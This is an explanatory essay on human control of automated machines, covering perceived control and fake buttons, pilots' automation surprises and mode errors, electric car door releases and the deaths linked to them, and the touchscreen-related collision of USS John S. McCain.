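How much control people believe they have may predict their feelings better than how much they actually have. *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, published in October 2025, describes a task combining electric shocks with bursts of noise. Participants who had control could end a trial by pressing the arrow key that matched a shape on a screen, but had to learn the matches by trial and error. The researchers report that changes in perceived control during the session predicted emotional reactions beyond what actual control could explain. A control that passengers don't notice or can't work out how to use may therefore do little to reassure them.

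A feeling of control in one situation may also carry over into another. Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, studied 768 adults, most of whom played a game in which they timed their actions to stop a spinning wheel. Players who felt less in control reported more stress, even after the researchers accounted for how hard the game seemed and how often people won.

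In the second part of the study, 201 people played a version of the game designed to give them a strong sense of control, while 94 watched relaxing videos. Both groups then faced either a stressful social test or a milder reading task. On the study's slider scale, stress rose by about 8 points less among the players than among the video watchers, and it fell further once the researchers had explained the task. However, the players had won money and kept busy while the others watched videos, so the comparison cannot show that control alone made the difference. The game also had no connection with the later stress, whereas a stop button is supposed to give passengers control over what worries them.

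### What people mean by panic

"Panic" has at least two meanings, which discussions of trapped passengers often confuse. In the caffeine experiment, it meant a panic attack. Telch and colleagues counted an attack only if the student reported panic and had at least four symptoms from a standard list that includes palpitations, sweating and trembling. A person can have a panic attack while sitting still, and fellow passengers may not notice.

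In accounts of disasters, "panic" usually means a crowd in blind flight, with people trampling or abandoning one another. Disaster researchers have found this to be rare. People in danger are often frightened, but they more commonly wait, look for information, help each other or try to find their own way out. Running from a fire is not irrational, even if it looks like panic to someone watching. The greater danger in a fire may be that people wait too long while they look for confirmation that the alarm is real.

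In a stalled elevator, by contrast, the greater danger can be a calm and determined attempt to escape. The brakes hold the car in place, so passengers are usually safe inside. If the car has stopped above a landing, forcing the doors can expose a gap between the car's floor and the landing that opens into the shaft. A passenger who climbs down can slip backward into the gap, and the car could start moving while someone is halfway out. Advice to trapped passengers, such as the University of Toronto's, therefore warns against forcing the doors.

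The same reasoning applies to a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane. A passenger who gets out may step in front of another vehicle, but if the car is on fire, staying inside is more dangerous. To choose correctly, the passenger needs to know what has gone wrong, what the traffic is doing and how soon help will arrive, and may know none of these things.

Perceived control could improve safety if it made people more willing to wait for trained rescuers. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Participants could not climb into an elevator shaft or walk into traffic, and their distress scores do not predict who would. Perceived control could also reduce safety, since a reassured passenger might stay too long in a car filling with smoke.

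The urge to get out probably varies a lot from person to person. *Disorder Relevant or Disorder Specific* compared 31 people with panic disorder, 36 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 33 with neither. Those with panic disorder scored higher than those with obsessive-compulsive disorder on questions about escape and avoidance, including how important it was to be able to leave easily in case they lost control. The questionnaire measured beliefs, not behavior in an emergency, but the passengers who would benefit most from a reassuring control may also be the most likely to force a door if they have no such control.

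### From the laboratory to the driverless car

All 39 students who received the antidote left it unused, yet the fearful ones among them still reported fewer symptoms. Similarly, most passengers on an ordinary ride in a driverless car would have no reason to press a stop button, but having one might still reassure them. A company could not tell from a low number of presses whether the button reassured passengers or was worthless.

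The comparison also fails in other ways. Telch and colleagues asked students not to take the antidote, just as Glass and Singer asked people not to press the button, so neither experiment shows how often people use a control when nobody discourages them. A passenger who stops a car in a busy lane also affects other road users, whereas taking the antidote would have affected only the student who took it.

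Wanting a stop button, using it and trusting the car more because of it are also separate matters. A passenger might ask for a button because they distrust the car. The button could increase their trust by offering a way out, or reduce it by suggesting that they will need one. Surveys can measure whether passengers want a button, but measuring its use and its effect on trust requires rides with and without one, including some in which the car does something unexpected. The button's effect on a smooth trip is a poor guide to its effect when the car has just stopped for no visible reason.

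### Buttons that do nothing

Door-close buttons in elevators are an everyday counterpart to Sanderson's dial. Many people suspect that these buttons are fake, and some are disconnected. Others work only at certain times. American accessibility standards require elevator doors to stay open for a minimum period so that slower passengers can get in, and pressing the button during that time may have no effect. The same button does close the doors in firefighters' service, so it may be essential to firefighters even if it seems not to work for passengers.

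Passengers can believe that a door-close button works even when it does nothing, because the doors soon close anyway. Pedestrians can make the same mistake at some crossings where the signals run on a fixed timer. The belief does little harm if only a few seconds' delay is at stake.

A fake button could do much more harm in an emergency. Someone who presses a fake door-close button to keep out a threatening person may wait for the doors to close when they should be getting out of the elevator. A fake stop button in a driverless car would be worse, because a passenger who smelled smoke might keep pressing it before calling for help. Passengers who discover that one button is fake may also stop trusting the real ones beside it, including the help button.

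The possible benefit is small by comparison. The experiments offer some evidence that a false sense of control reduces distress, mainly among anxious people and for minutes. The evidence that it prevents panic attacks is contradictory. A working control can provide the same comfort and also help when someone needs it. A fake one's only advantage is that it can't stop the machine at the wrong moment. If that is the concern, designers can leave the control out and offer passengers information and a working line to staff. Information may also be calming. Telch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which patients with panic disorder were less likely to panic after inhaling carbon dioxide if someone had fully explained its effects beforehand.

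## How automation surprises the people who rely on it

Like a fake button that does nothing, a working control can mislead people if the machine has changed mode and the same action now has a different effect. Most research on these surprises concerns airline pilots, who have far more training and better instruments than elevator passengers or car drivers. Even so, pilots in one survey reported about three surprises a year.

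### The steps of a surprise

A surprise typically has five steps. A person expects the machine to do something, the machine's state changes without the person noticing, and it behaves differently than expected. The person then finds out late and tries to intervene in the time left. Degani, for example, did not realize that his cruise control was still engaged until the car jolted forward on the exit ramp.

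People sometimes lose track of which mode a machine is in and make a mode error, doing what would be right in a different mode. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an airliner on which pilots use the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle, depending on the mode. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same on this display as an angle of 2.5 degrees. Automation can also change mode without a command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. Users can then make an error by failing to act, whereas older devices changed only in response to their users, so trouble came from doing something wrong.

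People tend to detect a change of mode late because they notice its result first. Woods and Sarter concluded that crews generally discovered their mistake from the aircraft's behavior, not from the displays. For example, the aircraft would fly past the point where it should have started descending, or climb through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then the crew might not have enough time to recover.

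Removing feedback makes it harder to notice a change and detect its effects. Designers of some newer cockpits reduced or removed cues such as moving throttles and engine noise. Removing a control also makes it harder to respond. A rider in a destination-dispatch elevator may realize at once that the car is going to the wrong floor, but without floor buttons can do nothing until it stops.

A control that people don't know how to use can fail them in the same way. One crew told Sarter and Woods that during a final approach, air traffic control suddenly asked them to hold their altitude and turn left. They tried to select two other modes, but neither replaced the approach mode, so they turned off all the automatic flight systems. They could recover because they had a way to turn those systems off and the skill to fly by hand.

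### The MD-88 that climbed past its altitude

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators of two twin-engine airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyzes one of the altitude errors from that study, known as the "kill-the-capture" surprise. A captain made a routine adjustment to the rate of climb and unknowingly canceled the autopilot's instruction to level off.

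The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical-speed mode it holds a chosen rate of climb, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the chosen airspeed, and in altitude-hold mode it stays at its present height. Pilots can arm a separate setting, altitude capture, that ends the climb at a chosen altitude. If they don't arm it, the aircraft keeps climbing. Near the chosen altitude, the autopilot automatically enters a fourth pitch mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. Entering this mode disarms altitude capture.

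The crew had abandoned a landing and leveled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, and set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute. As the plane passed 4,000 feet, he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered leveling-off mode, and he turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute a tenth of a second after that.

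| Event | Pitch mode | Altitude capture | What the captain probably expects | What the aircraft will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet and a rate of climb | Vertical speed | Armed | Level off at 5,000 | Level off at 5,000 |
| Captain switches to airspeed mode | Airspeed | Armed | Level off at 5,000 | Level off at 5,000 |
| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Leveling off | Disarmed | Level off at 5,000 | Level off at 5,000 |
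| Captain turns the vertical-speed wheel | Vertical speed | Disarmed | Level off at 5,000 | Keep climbing |

If the captain had turned the wheel a few seconds earlier, he would have changed only the speed of the climb. He turned it a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed mode, too soon for anyone to have read the change on the display. He then had roughly 15 seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, but the only warning that nothing would stop the climb was a small window that had gone from "ALT" to blank.

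As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude-hold button, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet, high enough to risk entering airspace assigned to someone else. His explanation was wrong. Altitude capture had armed, but his own adjustment had stopped it from working. A pilot who misunderstands what caused a surprise may well repeat the action that caused it.

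Many pilots have trouble explaining this kind of event even with time to think. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots why an aircraft might behave unexpectedly in several situations. In one, the autopilot is just beginning to level off when air traffic control assigns a lower altitude. The pilot enters it, and the aircraft keeps climbing without leveling off. Of the 89 pilots asked about this case, 44 gave only acceptable explanations, 37 gave no acceptable ones, and 8 gave a mixture.

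The pilots were better at explaining the automation's behavior when the same problem also occurs in manual flying. About 83 percent gave explanations that were all acceptable for why an aircraft overshot a radio beam after a sharp turn, compared with 21 percent for a programmed descent that missed its altitude limits. Flight experience did not predict how well they did. Altitude capture has no counterpart in manual flying, so pilots may learn little about it from thousands of hours of flying by hand.

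### Checking an autopilot against a pilot's beliefs

Rushby, a computer scientist, wanted to find such surprises before a pilot ran into them. He described the autopilot as a state machine, a list of the system's possible states and the events that move it from one to another. Each state combined one of the four pitch modes with whether altitude capture was armed or disarmed. He left out speeds, exact altitudes and everything else that did not affect mode changes.

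He then used the same form to describe a plausible mental model, the pilot's working picture of the autopilot. In it, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and altitude capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot disarms it. The two descriptions agree if the pilot expects the aircraft to level off whenever it is going to, and only then. In Rushby's model, the pilot should therefore expect it to level off whenever altitude capture is armed or the autopilot is in leveling-off mode, and not otherwise.

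A program called Murφ tried the pilot's actions and the aircraft's movements in different orders and checked for agreement after each step. In 0.24 seconds it found a sequence that broke the rule: the pilot arms altitude capture, the aircraft nears the chosen altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. These are the essential steps of the captain's mistake.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the flaw by examining a specification by hand. They suggested keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. Rushby made the change, ran the program again and found a new surprise. If a pilot pressed altitude hold partway through a climb, the revised autopilot would disarm altitude capture while the pilot still expected it to work later. Rushby then changed the design so that pressing altitude hold only suspended altitude capture.

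The next run revealed another mismatch. If a pilot pressed the altitude-capture button again to cancel the capture after leveling off had begun, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby thought the best remedy was not obvious, and for simplicity he made the button do nothing during this phase. The program then found no mismatch in any of the seven states the system could reach. This last repair removed a surprise by reducing the pilot's control, since the pilot would now have to change pitch mode before the button worked.

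Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot whose memory of the altitude-capture setting could become wrong at any moment, and the program found many mismatches. He then added a light showing whether altitude capture was armed and had the simulated pilot check it before every action. The program still found mismatches, because the pilot's memory could go wrong between actions. Rushby reasoned that mismatches mattered only just after the pilot had acted, and when he checked only at those moments, the program found none. The result supports giving pilots better feedback, but it assumes the pilot always looks at the light.

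Model checking can examine every sequence in a simplified system, whereas test pilots can try only a few in a realistic one. But Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and the pilot in his model had unlimited attention and never confused one mental model with another. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with simulation to look for surprises early in design, in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*.

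### What pilots knew about their own aircraft

A survey by Earl Wiener found that about 55 percent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience on the aircraft were still surprised by its automation. About 20 percent said there were modes or features they did not understand. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a programmed route and height profile for most of a flight.

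A questionnaire sent to 887 pilots at one airline drew 135 replies. The pilots made 54 reports of entries that the computer rejected, 38 of trouble understanding its vertical navigation, and 28 of mode changes they had not commanded. Only about 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with problems to report may have been more likely to reply, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common each problem was.

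One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They didn't update the cruise altitude in the computer, which had little effect at first. But the aircraft didn't start descending at the planned point, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the automation made the recovery harder by putting the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The rapid descent set off an air traffic control alert, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum permitted speed.

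Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered routine tasks but struggled to apply what they knew to unusual situations. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles did during a normal takeoff but be unable to say what would happen if the crew abandoned the takeoff.

To test this more directly, the researchers asked 20 airline pilots to fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had experience flying the aircraft and six were finishing their training. The pilots carried out ordinary tasks, dealt with a failure and answered questions about what they would do in other situations. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the main routine tasks, but most did badly on several unusual ones.

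One question was how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Below 64 knots, the system pushes the throttle levers forward to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Of the four who did, one thought it was standard procedure but did not know why it mattered. Pulling the levers back overrides the automation without switching it off, as pressing the gas pedal did in Degani's car.

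The pilots also had trouble getting out of the automatic approach mode. Only three of them could name all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. If air traffic control ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft, the pilots might not have time to experiment.

The researchers then cut off the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The symbols for that signal disappeared from the main flight display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The researchers did not measure the delays precisely, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods concluded that a disappearing symbol may be a poor warning. This finding helps explain why a blank window failed to alert the MD-88 captain.

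Experience helped with some problems. Five of the six pilots in training entered a new target at least once without activating a mode to follow it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge, and some had not known about them. After the flight, pilots made comments such as "I never knew that I did not know this."

The study shows that trained pilots can have serious gaps in their understanding, but it doesn't show how often those gaps cause trouble in flight. The researchers deliberately chose tasks they expected to be difficult. For the abandoned takeoff and the approach mode, they tested what pilots said they would do, and a pilot who forgot to mention a step might still remember it in the cockpit.

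Sarter and Woods later collected reports of surprises from Airbus A320 pilots, because the earlier studies had covered aircraft with older designs that were similar to each other. The A320's automation had more authority and could do more without immediate instructions. Woods and Sarter's 1998 conclusions about late detection drew on their continuing cockpit studies.

Sarter and Woods describe an earlier mode error that led to the crash of an A320 at Bangalore, India. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude when the pilot selected a lower one, the selection triggered a mode that reduced the engines to idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew did not discover this until ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover. As in the MD-88, an ordinary adjustment had an unexpected effect because the automation was already leveling off.

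### How often surprises happen

Most surprises end harmlessly. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. The survey asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations for the surprises.

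About 90 percent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged an aircraft. The researchers estimated that a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years. These figures rely on pilots' memories and leave out anything the pilots never noticed. The crews could also usually step in, so the figures are weak evidence about passengers who have no controls.

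### Inattention or poor information

The first explanation, by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, focuses on the individual. When automation works well for a long time, people trust it too much and pay less attention, until they miss something important. The main remedy is to train people to resist complacency. Alarms and a second crew member should also help, since they can draw attention to what the pilot has missed.

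The rival account, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, starts with the situation pilots face, in which they are always trying to make sense of incomplete and sometimes conflicting information. They interpret each new sign in light of what they already believe, and are surprised when the evidence no longer fits. Rankin and colleagues recommend practice with ambiguous situations. Researchers who see the pilot and the cockpit as one system also recommend changing the displays and the automation.

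De Boer and Dekker tested these accounts against three of the survey's answers and concluded that all three favored the second. Their strongest evidence is that 106 of 180 pilots reported no change in their trust in the automation after a surprise, and only 17 reported a large change. They took the complacency account to predict a sharp drop in trust. But this evidence is not decisive, because Parasuraman and Manzey wrote only that a single contradiction "may" cause such a drop.

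The evidence on how surprises are detected is weaker. About 89 percent of the pilots noticed the surprise themselves, while 7 percent credited an alarm and 5 percent a colleague. De Boer and Dekker concluded that people can correct a mistaken understanding without outside help. But the survey asked pilots about a moment when they had exclaimed in surprise, which probably favored cases they had noticed themselves.

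The evidence about causes is the weakest. Pilots could choose several causes, and 63 percent blamed a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker counted these answers as a lack of understanding, because they thought aviation systems are so reliable that most of the supposed malfunctions were probably normal behavior. Their interpretation may be right, but it differs from the cause the pilots reported.

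The percentages for different causes are also not directly comparable. The reported 12 percent for too much trust or complacency (38 cases) is a share of all 315 causes the pilots selected, whereas the 63 percent for malfunctions is a share of the 180 surprises. As a share of surprises, too much trust or complacency comes to 21 percent, slightly more than the 19 percent for lack of knowledge if that figure was calculated the same way. Pilots may also be reluctant to call themselves complacent. The survey therefore gives some support to the second explanation but does not rule out the first, and both may apply in the same cockpit.

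Training alone is unlikely to be enough under either explanation. De Boer and Dekker quote an aviation industry safety team that had found that training could not completely eliminate these errors. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) discusses an accident in which pilots had no appropriate training, written guidance or documentation for an automation problem. Advice to monitor more carefully would not have told that crew what to look for.

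Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the problem with automation was inappropriate feedback and interaction, not "over-automation". On this view, designers can leave work automated, but they must make clear what the automation is doing. Sarter and Woods cite Norman's argument, and several of their findings support it. The information pilots needed was often in the cockpit, but they had to gather it from several displays and interpret it while flying. The vanishing guidance symbols are an especially clear example.

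Better feedback would not solve every problem. The pilots who did not know how to abandon a takeoff also did not understand how the throttles worked, and a display that showed only the current mode would not have told them what the levers would do next. Sarter and Woods therefore recommend fewer and simpler modes as well as clearer displays and better training. Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can simplify the automation much, because it has to handle complicated flying conditions. They would teach pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target.

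## Controls moved behind electric power and software

The airline crew who turned off every automatic system on their final approach could do so because the aircraft still responded to manual control. A backup helps only if it keeps working when the main system fails. A car whose doors open by electric motor may have no manual backup, or may have one that the person inside can't find.

### Why a backup can fail with the main system

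Suppose the power to a car door fails once in 1,000 events, and a separate mechanical release fails once in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen once in 100,000 events (1/1,000 × 1/100). Now suppose the backup is instead a second electric switch on the same power supply. A power failure is then a common-cause failure, because it disables both switches. The door has no working control at least once in 1,000 events, which is 100 times as often. The second switch still helps if the first one breaks.

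The first calculation assumed that the power and the mechanical release fail independently, which may not be true in a crash. The release might fail in only one of every 100 power failures if most of them are flat batteries in parked cars. But a collision that cuts the power may also bend the door frame or injure the person who has to pull the lever. If all the power failures came from crashes like that, and the release failed in one of every four, both would fail once in 4,000 events even though they share no wiring.

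For the people inside, a release they can't find has also failed. If half of them can't find it, they will be unable to open the door at least once in 2,000 events, however well built the lever is. These figures are only illustrative, but this is why a backup's position and labeling can matter more than its mechanical reliability.

### How an electric door latch works

In a conventional car door, the force of a person's hand on the handle pulls a cable or rod that frees the latch from a metal loop on the door frame. With an electric latch, the handle or button only sends a signal, and a small motor releases the latch. Many cars with electric latches have exterior handles that sit flush with the body to reduce drag. According to Tesla's Model S manual, the handles retract again if nobody uses them within ten seconds.

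The latches run on a low-voltage supply, usually 12 volts, rather than directly on the large battery that drives the wheels, so the doors can fail to open even when that battery has plenty of charge. A severe collision can also knock out the low-voltage supply and keep flush handles from coming out, and ice and rain can jam them, according to *车门把手强制国标落地倒计时* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). Some expensive models, such as the NIO ES9, have two power feeds, two communication lines and a mechanical backup. The second feed protects against a broken wire, but a crash could cut both feeds.

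If a 2022 Tesla Model 3 loses power, a person in a front seat can open the door by pulling up a lever in front of the window switches. According to NHTSA's *Emergency egress controls are not readily accessible and clearly identifiable* (2026), the manual's picture of the lever shows no label on it, and the back doors have no mechanical release.

Some Tesla Model Ys have a manual release for the rear doors. To use it, a passenger must take a mat out of the door pocket, remove a cover and pull a cable, according to Digi24's *Mașini în flăcări, victime, anchete, procese peste tot pe glob*, a Romanian news report. Rear passengers are often children or guests, who are unlikely to have read the owner's manual. Even owners may never have used the front lever, since the Model 3 manual tells them to use it only if the car has no power or they need it for another reason.

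Rescuers have the fewest options, and on the 2021 Model Y they have no mechanical way to open a door from outside. The manual describes how to restore power to the locks by connecting a separate 12-volt source to two points on the outside of the car. A passerby at a burning car would be unlikely to know this procedure or have the equipment for it.

### Parents locked out of their cars

In September 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 174,290 2021 Model Ys. NHTSA's *Electronic door handles become inoperative* (2025) describes nine complaints from owners who could not open their doors. Most often, a parent had got out to take a child from the back seat, or had just put a child in, and could not reopen the door. Four of the owners reported breaking a window.

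Repair invoices showed that mechanics had replaced the low-voltage battery afterwards, but none of the owners reported a low-battery warning beforehand. The cars had mechanical releases inside, but a small child might not be able to reach or operate one, even with a parent giving instructions from outside. NHTSA noted the particular danger of a child being trapped in a hot car.

The file lists no crashes, injuries or deaths, so it is not evidence about people trapped in burning cars, although news reports often mention such cases alongside the investigation. The agency limited the investigation to opening the doors from outside because that was the only situation with no manual method. The German financial news report *Teslas Türgriff-Problem* (wallstreet-online, October 26, 2026) still described the investigation as under way.

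### Counting deaths after crashes

No American agency publishes complete figures for people who died because they could not open a car door. Bloomberg's reporters tried to count these deaths in 2025. Centro's *At Least 15 People Have Died in Tesla Crashes* (2025) explains that the reporters got records from NHTSA of every fatal American crash involving a fire from 2012 to 2023, and searched for cases from 2024 and 2025 themselves. They reviewed police and fire reports, autopsies, photographs, emergency calls and body-camera footage. They found a dozen incidents in which people inside or outside a burning Tesla could not open its doors, and at least 15 deaths to which the doors contributed.

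The total probably misses some cases, since investigators often can't tell what happened between the impact and the fire. Oninvest, a financial news site, notes that they may not even know whether the person was trying to get out. Some of the people counted might have died even if the doors had worked. A crash in Wisconsin killed five people in a Model S. At least two of them can be heard on emergency calls, and one says "I'm stuck", but Carscoops, a car news site, reports that it is unclear whether the other three survived the impact.

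More than half of the deaths in Bloomberg's count came after November 2024, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Door Malfunctions Have Led To 15 Deaths Following Crashes*. This doesn't establish that the doors became more dangerous, because Bloomberg used a different method to find the cases from 2024 and 2025 and did not adjust the count for the number of Teslas on the road.

The clearest evidence that working doors would have saved lives comes from Germany, where two teenagers died in 2022 in the back of a Tesla Model S whose rear doors would not open. Experts from the German vehicle-inspection company Dekra concluded that rescuers could still have got them out if the doors had worked.

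SDNA's *Tesla*, a Greek news report, gives a wider count of at least 28 deaths worldwide: Bloomberg's 15 in the United States, eight in Germany since 2018, four in a single fire in Toronto in 2024, and one in South Korea. The count includes only publicly known crashes in which the doors apparently failed to open, so it would miss deaths in any country where no journalist or court has looked into such crashes.

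The South Korean case shows how hard it can be to establish the cause. On October 10, 2024, a Model Y hit a wall near Anseong and caught fire. A passing truck driver tried to open the door but couldn't, and the car's driver died. Investigators found the cables for the manual releases in the wreck, but could not tell whether the releases had worked or whether the driver could have reached them. The fire had destroyed a memory card with the car's data. The fire service attributed the death to a rapid rise in temperature as the battery cells overheated, which suggests the driver had very little time. In October 2026 a consumer group filed a criminal complaint against Tesla's Korean subsidiary and three of its managers.

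Other manufacturers' cars have the same problem. Bloomberg found similar systems in roughly 70 models on sale in the United States. In October 2025 rescuers in Chengdu, China, could not open the doors of a burning Xiaomi SU7 Ultra, and the driver, who had reportedly been drinking, died. These deaths do not mean that electric cars are unusually likely to burn. In Norway in 2025, gasoline and diesel cars caught fire about seven times as often, per registered vehicle, as electric and hybrid cars, though this may be partly because electric cars are newer.

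### What American regulators have done

Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, asked NHTSA in November 2025 to investigate the emergency releases in 2022 Model 3s. *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026) reports that his doors stopped working after a head-on collision and a fire, and he had to climb into the back and escape through a window. NHTSA denied the petition in July 2026. It had found only one such complaint among about 179,000 cars, and it was about Clouse's own car.

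The small number of complaints is weak evidence that the releases are easy to find, because most owners never need them and anyone who dies looking for one cannot report the problem. NHTSA acknowledged that a concealed release could prevent people from escaping a crash or fire, but it found no likely "safety related defect" that would justify an investigation. The current federal standard for door locks and latches is mainly meant to stop doors from flying open and throwing people out. It does not require a mechanical release to be labeled or placed in a particular location.

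At the same time, the agency granted a separate petition for a new standard requiring a "robust and obvious" way out of every car. This only starts the process of writing a rule. Kovac quotes an NHTSA spokesperson, who said the agency had not decided to issue a standard, and a lawyer for a road-safety group, who said some vehicle-safety rules have taken up to 15 years. A House committee approved a bill in May 2026 that would force the agency to act, but neither chamber of Congress had passed it by late July.

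### Tesla's changes

In September 2025 Tesla's design chief, Franz von Holzhausen, said the company was working on combining the electronic and manual door releases, which were in separate places. A person would pull the usual lever for the electric latch and, if nothing happened, pull it further to work the mechanical one. He said this would be more intuitive in "a panic situation", according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Is Redesigning Door Handles That Drew Safety Scrutiny* (2025). InsideEVs' *Could The Cybercab Preview Tesla's New Door Release?* raises the question of whether all four doors will get the combined release.

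With this design, people wouldn't have to find or remember a second control, since they tend to pull harder on a handle that doesn't respond. It would not help rescuers unless Tesla also changed the outside of the door.

Cars already on the road need other remedies. In August 2026 Tesla and eight other manufacturers announced a recall of about 4.3 million vehicles in China, 2.98 million of them Teslas. The Chinese regulator's reason was that the mechanical releases were similar in color to the surrounding trim and so hard to spot, according to Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026). The Straits Times' *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* (2026) reports that Tesla agreed to add warning labels and update the software so that the windows open automatically after a collision.

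The labels should help people who can reach a release. Open windows could also help rear passengers and rescuers, but the window motors need electricity too. The software would have to detect the crash and lower the windows before the power failed, so a collision that cut power immediately could disable both the doors and the windows.

The United States has had no equivalent recall. Digital Trends' *Tesla’s hidden door problem might end up fixing every car in America* reports that Tesla already fits more prominent mechanical releases to some cars it sells in China.

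### China's rule on door handles

China was the first country to ban car door handles that work only by electricity. Its industry ministry announced a mandatory standard in February 2026 that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Every door except the tailgate must have a mechanical release both inside and outside (China Daily, *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*, 2026). Newly approved models must comply fully by January 1, 2028, and models that already have approval by January 1, 2029.

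The standard also requires exterior handles to always leave a space for the hand of at least 60 by 20 by 25 millimeters, which rules out handles that lie flush until a motor pushes them out. At least one interior handle must be in plain view of the occupant and within 300 millimeters of the edge of the door, according to ETV Bharat's *China Bans Flush Door Handles In Cars* (2026). The mechanical linkage must withstand a force of 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person, and still open the door.

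China Daily's *Concealed door handle ban to boost safety* (2026) reports that after a crash, rescuers must be able to open doors from outside without tools, but only on the side away from the impact. The limit is realistic because no handle can guarantee that a crushed door will open. The rule is meant to keep at least one exit working.

In October 2026 the ministry proposed going further, saying that some manufacturers had rushed out new models without enough validation. AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026) reports that from January 2027 companies seeking approval for a new model would have to submit more technical details about innovative designs and testing. Manufacturers had already begun to move away from flush door handles. In July, The Paper found partly recessed or conventional handles on new models from XPeng, Li Auto and others, although several new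 cars still had flush ones.

### The collision of USS John S. McCain

People can also lose a control when nothing has broken, if software moves it somewhere they don't expect. This happened on the destroyer USS John S. McCain early on August 21, 2017, as it approached Singapore through heavy traffic. The ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died.

The crew steered the ship and set its speed from touchscreen stations on the bridge. Software determined which station controlled the rudder and which controlled each of the two propeller shafts. The helmsman had been handling both steering and speed and was having trouble keeping the ship on course, so the captain ordered him to keep steering while a second sailor took over the throttles at the neighboring station, the lee helm.

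The Navy's report on the accident, published in 2017, found that the crew had transferred control of the steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect, so he reported a loss of steering, although the steering still worked from the lee helm. He had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to keep the ship straight. When control moved, the rudder returned to the center and the ship began to turn left, toward other vessels.

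The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the software was not linking the two throttles, and the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft kept turning at its earlier speed for more than a minute, which pushed the bow further to the left. The crew regained control of the steering about three minutes after the helmsman's report, shortly before the collision but too late to avoid the tanker.

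| What the crew intended | What the system did | Effect on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Move only the throttles to the lee helm | Moved the steering too | Rudder centered, ship turned left |
| Slow both shafts | Slowed only the left shaft | Ship turned left more sharply |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, placed most of the responsibility on the Navy in its 2019 report. It found that poor oversight had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. Some of the sailors on watch had come from another ship with a different steering system. The NTSB also found that the touchscreens' design had made the crew's mistakes more likely.

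The steering was in a backup manual mode, in which the crew at one station could take over the steering without agreement from the other station. The computer-assisted modes had more protection against an accidental transfer, although manual mode sounds safer because it gives people more direct control. The crew made a mode error, and the display did not make the error clear to them in time.

Physical throttles would have made the second mistake easier to notice. A sailor who pushes two adjacent levers can feel whether both have moved, and anyone nearby can see if one is forward and the other back. On the touchscreen, the crew had to read the positions and check whether the software had linked the two controls. Levers would not have prevented the transfer of steering unless the designers had also changed how the stations exchanged control.

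In 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with this bridge system, after crews overwhelmingly asked for them in a fleet survey. The Navy presumably kept the software behind the levers, so the change restored the feel and visibility of the old controls but left the ships dependent on electronics.

### Touchscreens in cars

A car driver has to look for a touchscreen control as well as operate it, because the glass feels the same everywhere and the control may be under a different menu from one moment to the next. A physical knob stays in one place, so a driver can often find it by touch.

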